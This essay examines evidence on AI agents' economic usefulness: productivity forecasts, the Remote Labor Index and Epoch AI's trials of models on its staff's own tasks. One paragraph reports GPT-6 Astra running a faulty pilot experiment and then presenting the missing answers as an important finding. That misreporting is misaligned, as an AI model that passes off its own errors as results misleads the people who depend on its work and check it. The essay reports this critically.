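In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The modest results in records through December 2024 are closer to Acemoglu's forecast, but those records end before the period Amodei was describing.

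Humlum and Vestergaard compare the delay to the spread of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Companies often have to spend time and money on training and reorganisation before they benefit from a new technology, so measured productivity can stay flat or dip before it rises. The Danish results fit both such a delay and a technology with small benefits, and later records will be needed to tell which explanation is right.

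### Can agents do a whole project?

Newer agents can attempt a whole piece of work instead of helping a person with it. Few researchers appear to have run randomised trials of these agents in other professions. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Code, social scientists given access to the agent started more projects but did not produce more papers. Most of the other evidence comes from tests in which an agent works alone and people judge the result.

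The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis. Evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. When the test came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had better software for using tools, so the models themselves may not account for all of the progress.

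A success rate of 15.8% is low, but the rise from 2.5% can be enough to make an agent worth using. Suppose a freelancer gives every project to an agent first, spends 5% of the usual time checking the result, and does the project by hand if the result isn't good enough. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project takes 2.5% longer than without AI. At 15.8%, the freelancer gets 12% more done in the same time. The 5% is an assumption, and the gain would be larger if the failed attempts were partly useful.

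Freelance projects also leave out much of what an employee does. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but say that even a high score would not mean AI could do a whole profession's work. A freelancer's client has already decided what to order, and a developer in METR's trial similarly started from a bug that someone had already described.

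### Epoch AI's test on its own work

To test models on work closer to a real job, Epoch AI gave them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use the same tools as employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for a person (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

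This doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work, because every output would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones. The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. In planning research, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

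Two failures show where people were still necessary. GPT-6 Astra, which had to test other models in a small pilot experiment, set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person had to notice that the experiment was faulty, which takes more expertise than running it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to work from but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

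A draft that meets 65% of the requirements can still save time. Suppose a designer takes an hour to make a chart, and the AI's version needs 40 minutes to correct and five to check. The designer is then 1.33 times as fast using the AI. If the AI's chart needs no corrections, only the check remains, and the designer is 12 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from eliminating the last corrections, as it does in a job with weak links.

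Epoch AI has already removed one task, producing a basic chart, from the test. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing the task is sensible for a test that is supposed to stay difficult, but the 65% therefore leaves out work that AI already does well. If Epoch AI keeps removing such tasks, the score could stay level while AI takes over more of the organisation's work.

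In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. OpenAI, by contrast, advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A document can look professional and still rest on a faulty experiment, so Epoch AI and OpenAI may partly be judging different qualities. An employer who plans to use the work without checking it needs work that meets Epoch AI's standard.

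Epoch AI's work is also done almost entirely on computers, which makes it a favourable case for AI. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. But he notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one of many tasks. Even if an assistant did all their computer work perfectly, a nurse or a site manager could still spend most of the day as before.
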